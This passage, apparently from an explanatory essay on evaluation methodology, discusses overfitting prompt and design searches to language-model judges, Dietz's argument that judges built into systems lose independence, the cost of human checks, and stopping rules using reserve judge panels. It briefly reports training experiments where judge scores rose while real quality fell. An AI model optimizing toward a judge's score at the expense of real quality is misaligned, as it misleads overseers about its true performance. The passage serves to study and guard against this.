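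In the largest suite, scores rose 11.1 points on the 81 search cases and 10.5 on the 19 held-out cases, and Wahi considers the similarity unlikely to be a coincidence. But rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case, which is half of the held-out gain. The other holdouts had four to eight cases, so one case was worth 12 to 25 points. Wahi calls such a score "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement" and skipped the holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

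Five held-out cases are also too few to flag overfitting reliably. Suppose a change really helps, giving each case a 10% chance of newly passing and making none fail. All five would stay the same 59% of the time, and the rule would wrongly flag overfitting. With 19 cases, this would happen 14% of the time. A reserve panel with only a few judges can raise false alarms in the same way.

Wahi held out cases but not judges, so the parallel gains don't show whether another judge would have seen the same improvement.

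### Does the final check need people?

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that language-model judges lose their independence as developers adopt them. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people about existing systems that search for documents and answer questions from them. Developers then build the same judge into new systems, for example to rank search results. The judge now scores systems that contain its own preferences, so its earlier agreement with people no longer shows that it is reliable. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a keyword-ranking method, which would guarantee BM25 a perfect score.

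Dietz thinks that using several judges, hiding labels or varying prompts doesn't solve the problem, because developers can build each of these into their systems too. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* adds that judges from different model families still share training data. Dietz therefore calls for fresh human judgements in every evaluation cycle.

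This short position paper cites experiments by others but reports none of its own. When applied to objective search, its argument is more convincing across several projects than within one. A judge that the search never calls can't influence it, though the model that proposes candidates may already share some of that judge's preferences. The risk is greater later, when the team adds a useful reserve judge to its next search panel or trains a model on that judge's verdicts.

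Developers can also build past human opinions into a system, as OpenAI did when it trained a reward model on its contractors' rankings. They can't do this with opinions nobody has given yet, so it matters that the human judgements are new. New evaluators can still make the same errors as earlier ones, such as overlooking cyclists outside the frame. Dietz also accepts that building language-model judges into systems often improves them by human standards, so adapting to a judge is not always harmful.

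The time and money needed for human checks depend on the task. If 27 people each watch ten half-minute clips of each car, they spend four and a half hours in total, far less than the 50 hours that 16 processors needed for each round of driving in REvolve. Having 27 lawyers review contracts would cost far more. A reasonable compromise is to use language-model judges from unused model families for interim checks, and new people together with long-run driving records for the final check.

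### When to stop

The safest rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance, because this requires no information from the reserve. The search may then run too long, but it can still return an earlier candidate. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the search found its best prompt after 156 of 240 runs. The last two prompts were longer and scored worse on the validation tasks, so the search kept the earlier one. This worked because the judge didn't reward the extra length.

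The team could also stop when the search panel sees no clear improvement for two rounds. This leaves the reserve unused, but it fails if the panel's scores keep rising while real quality falls, as happened in several of the training experiments. To catch that, the team has to consult the reserve during the search and stop if the search panel's gain rises while the reserve's does not. It should wait for two such results in a row, since one could easily be due to chance. Going back to the round with the highest reserve score is sensible, but choosing a round by its score inflates that score, so the team needs other judges to measure the gain.

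With only ten reserve judges, the team should probably save them all for the end. If it used five for interim checks, the smallest excess that the final check could reliably detect would rise from 1.0 to 1.4 points. With thirty judges, it could use ten during the search and still reliably detect an excess of 0.7 points with the other twenty.

The team should also decide beforehand what it will do if the final check is disappointing. It can report the smaller gain or keep the original car. If it resumes the search instead, it needs a new reserve panel to check the next winner.
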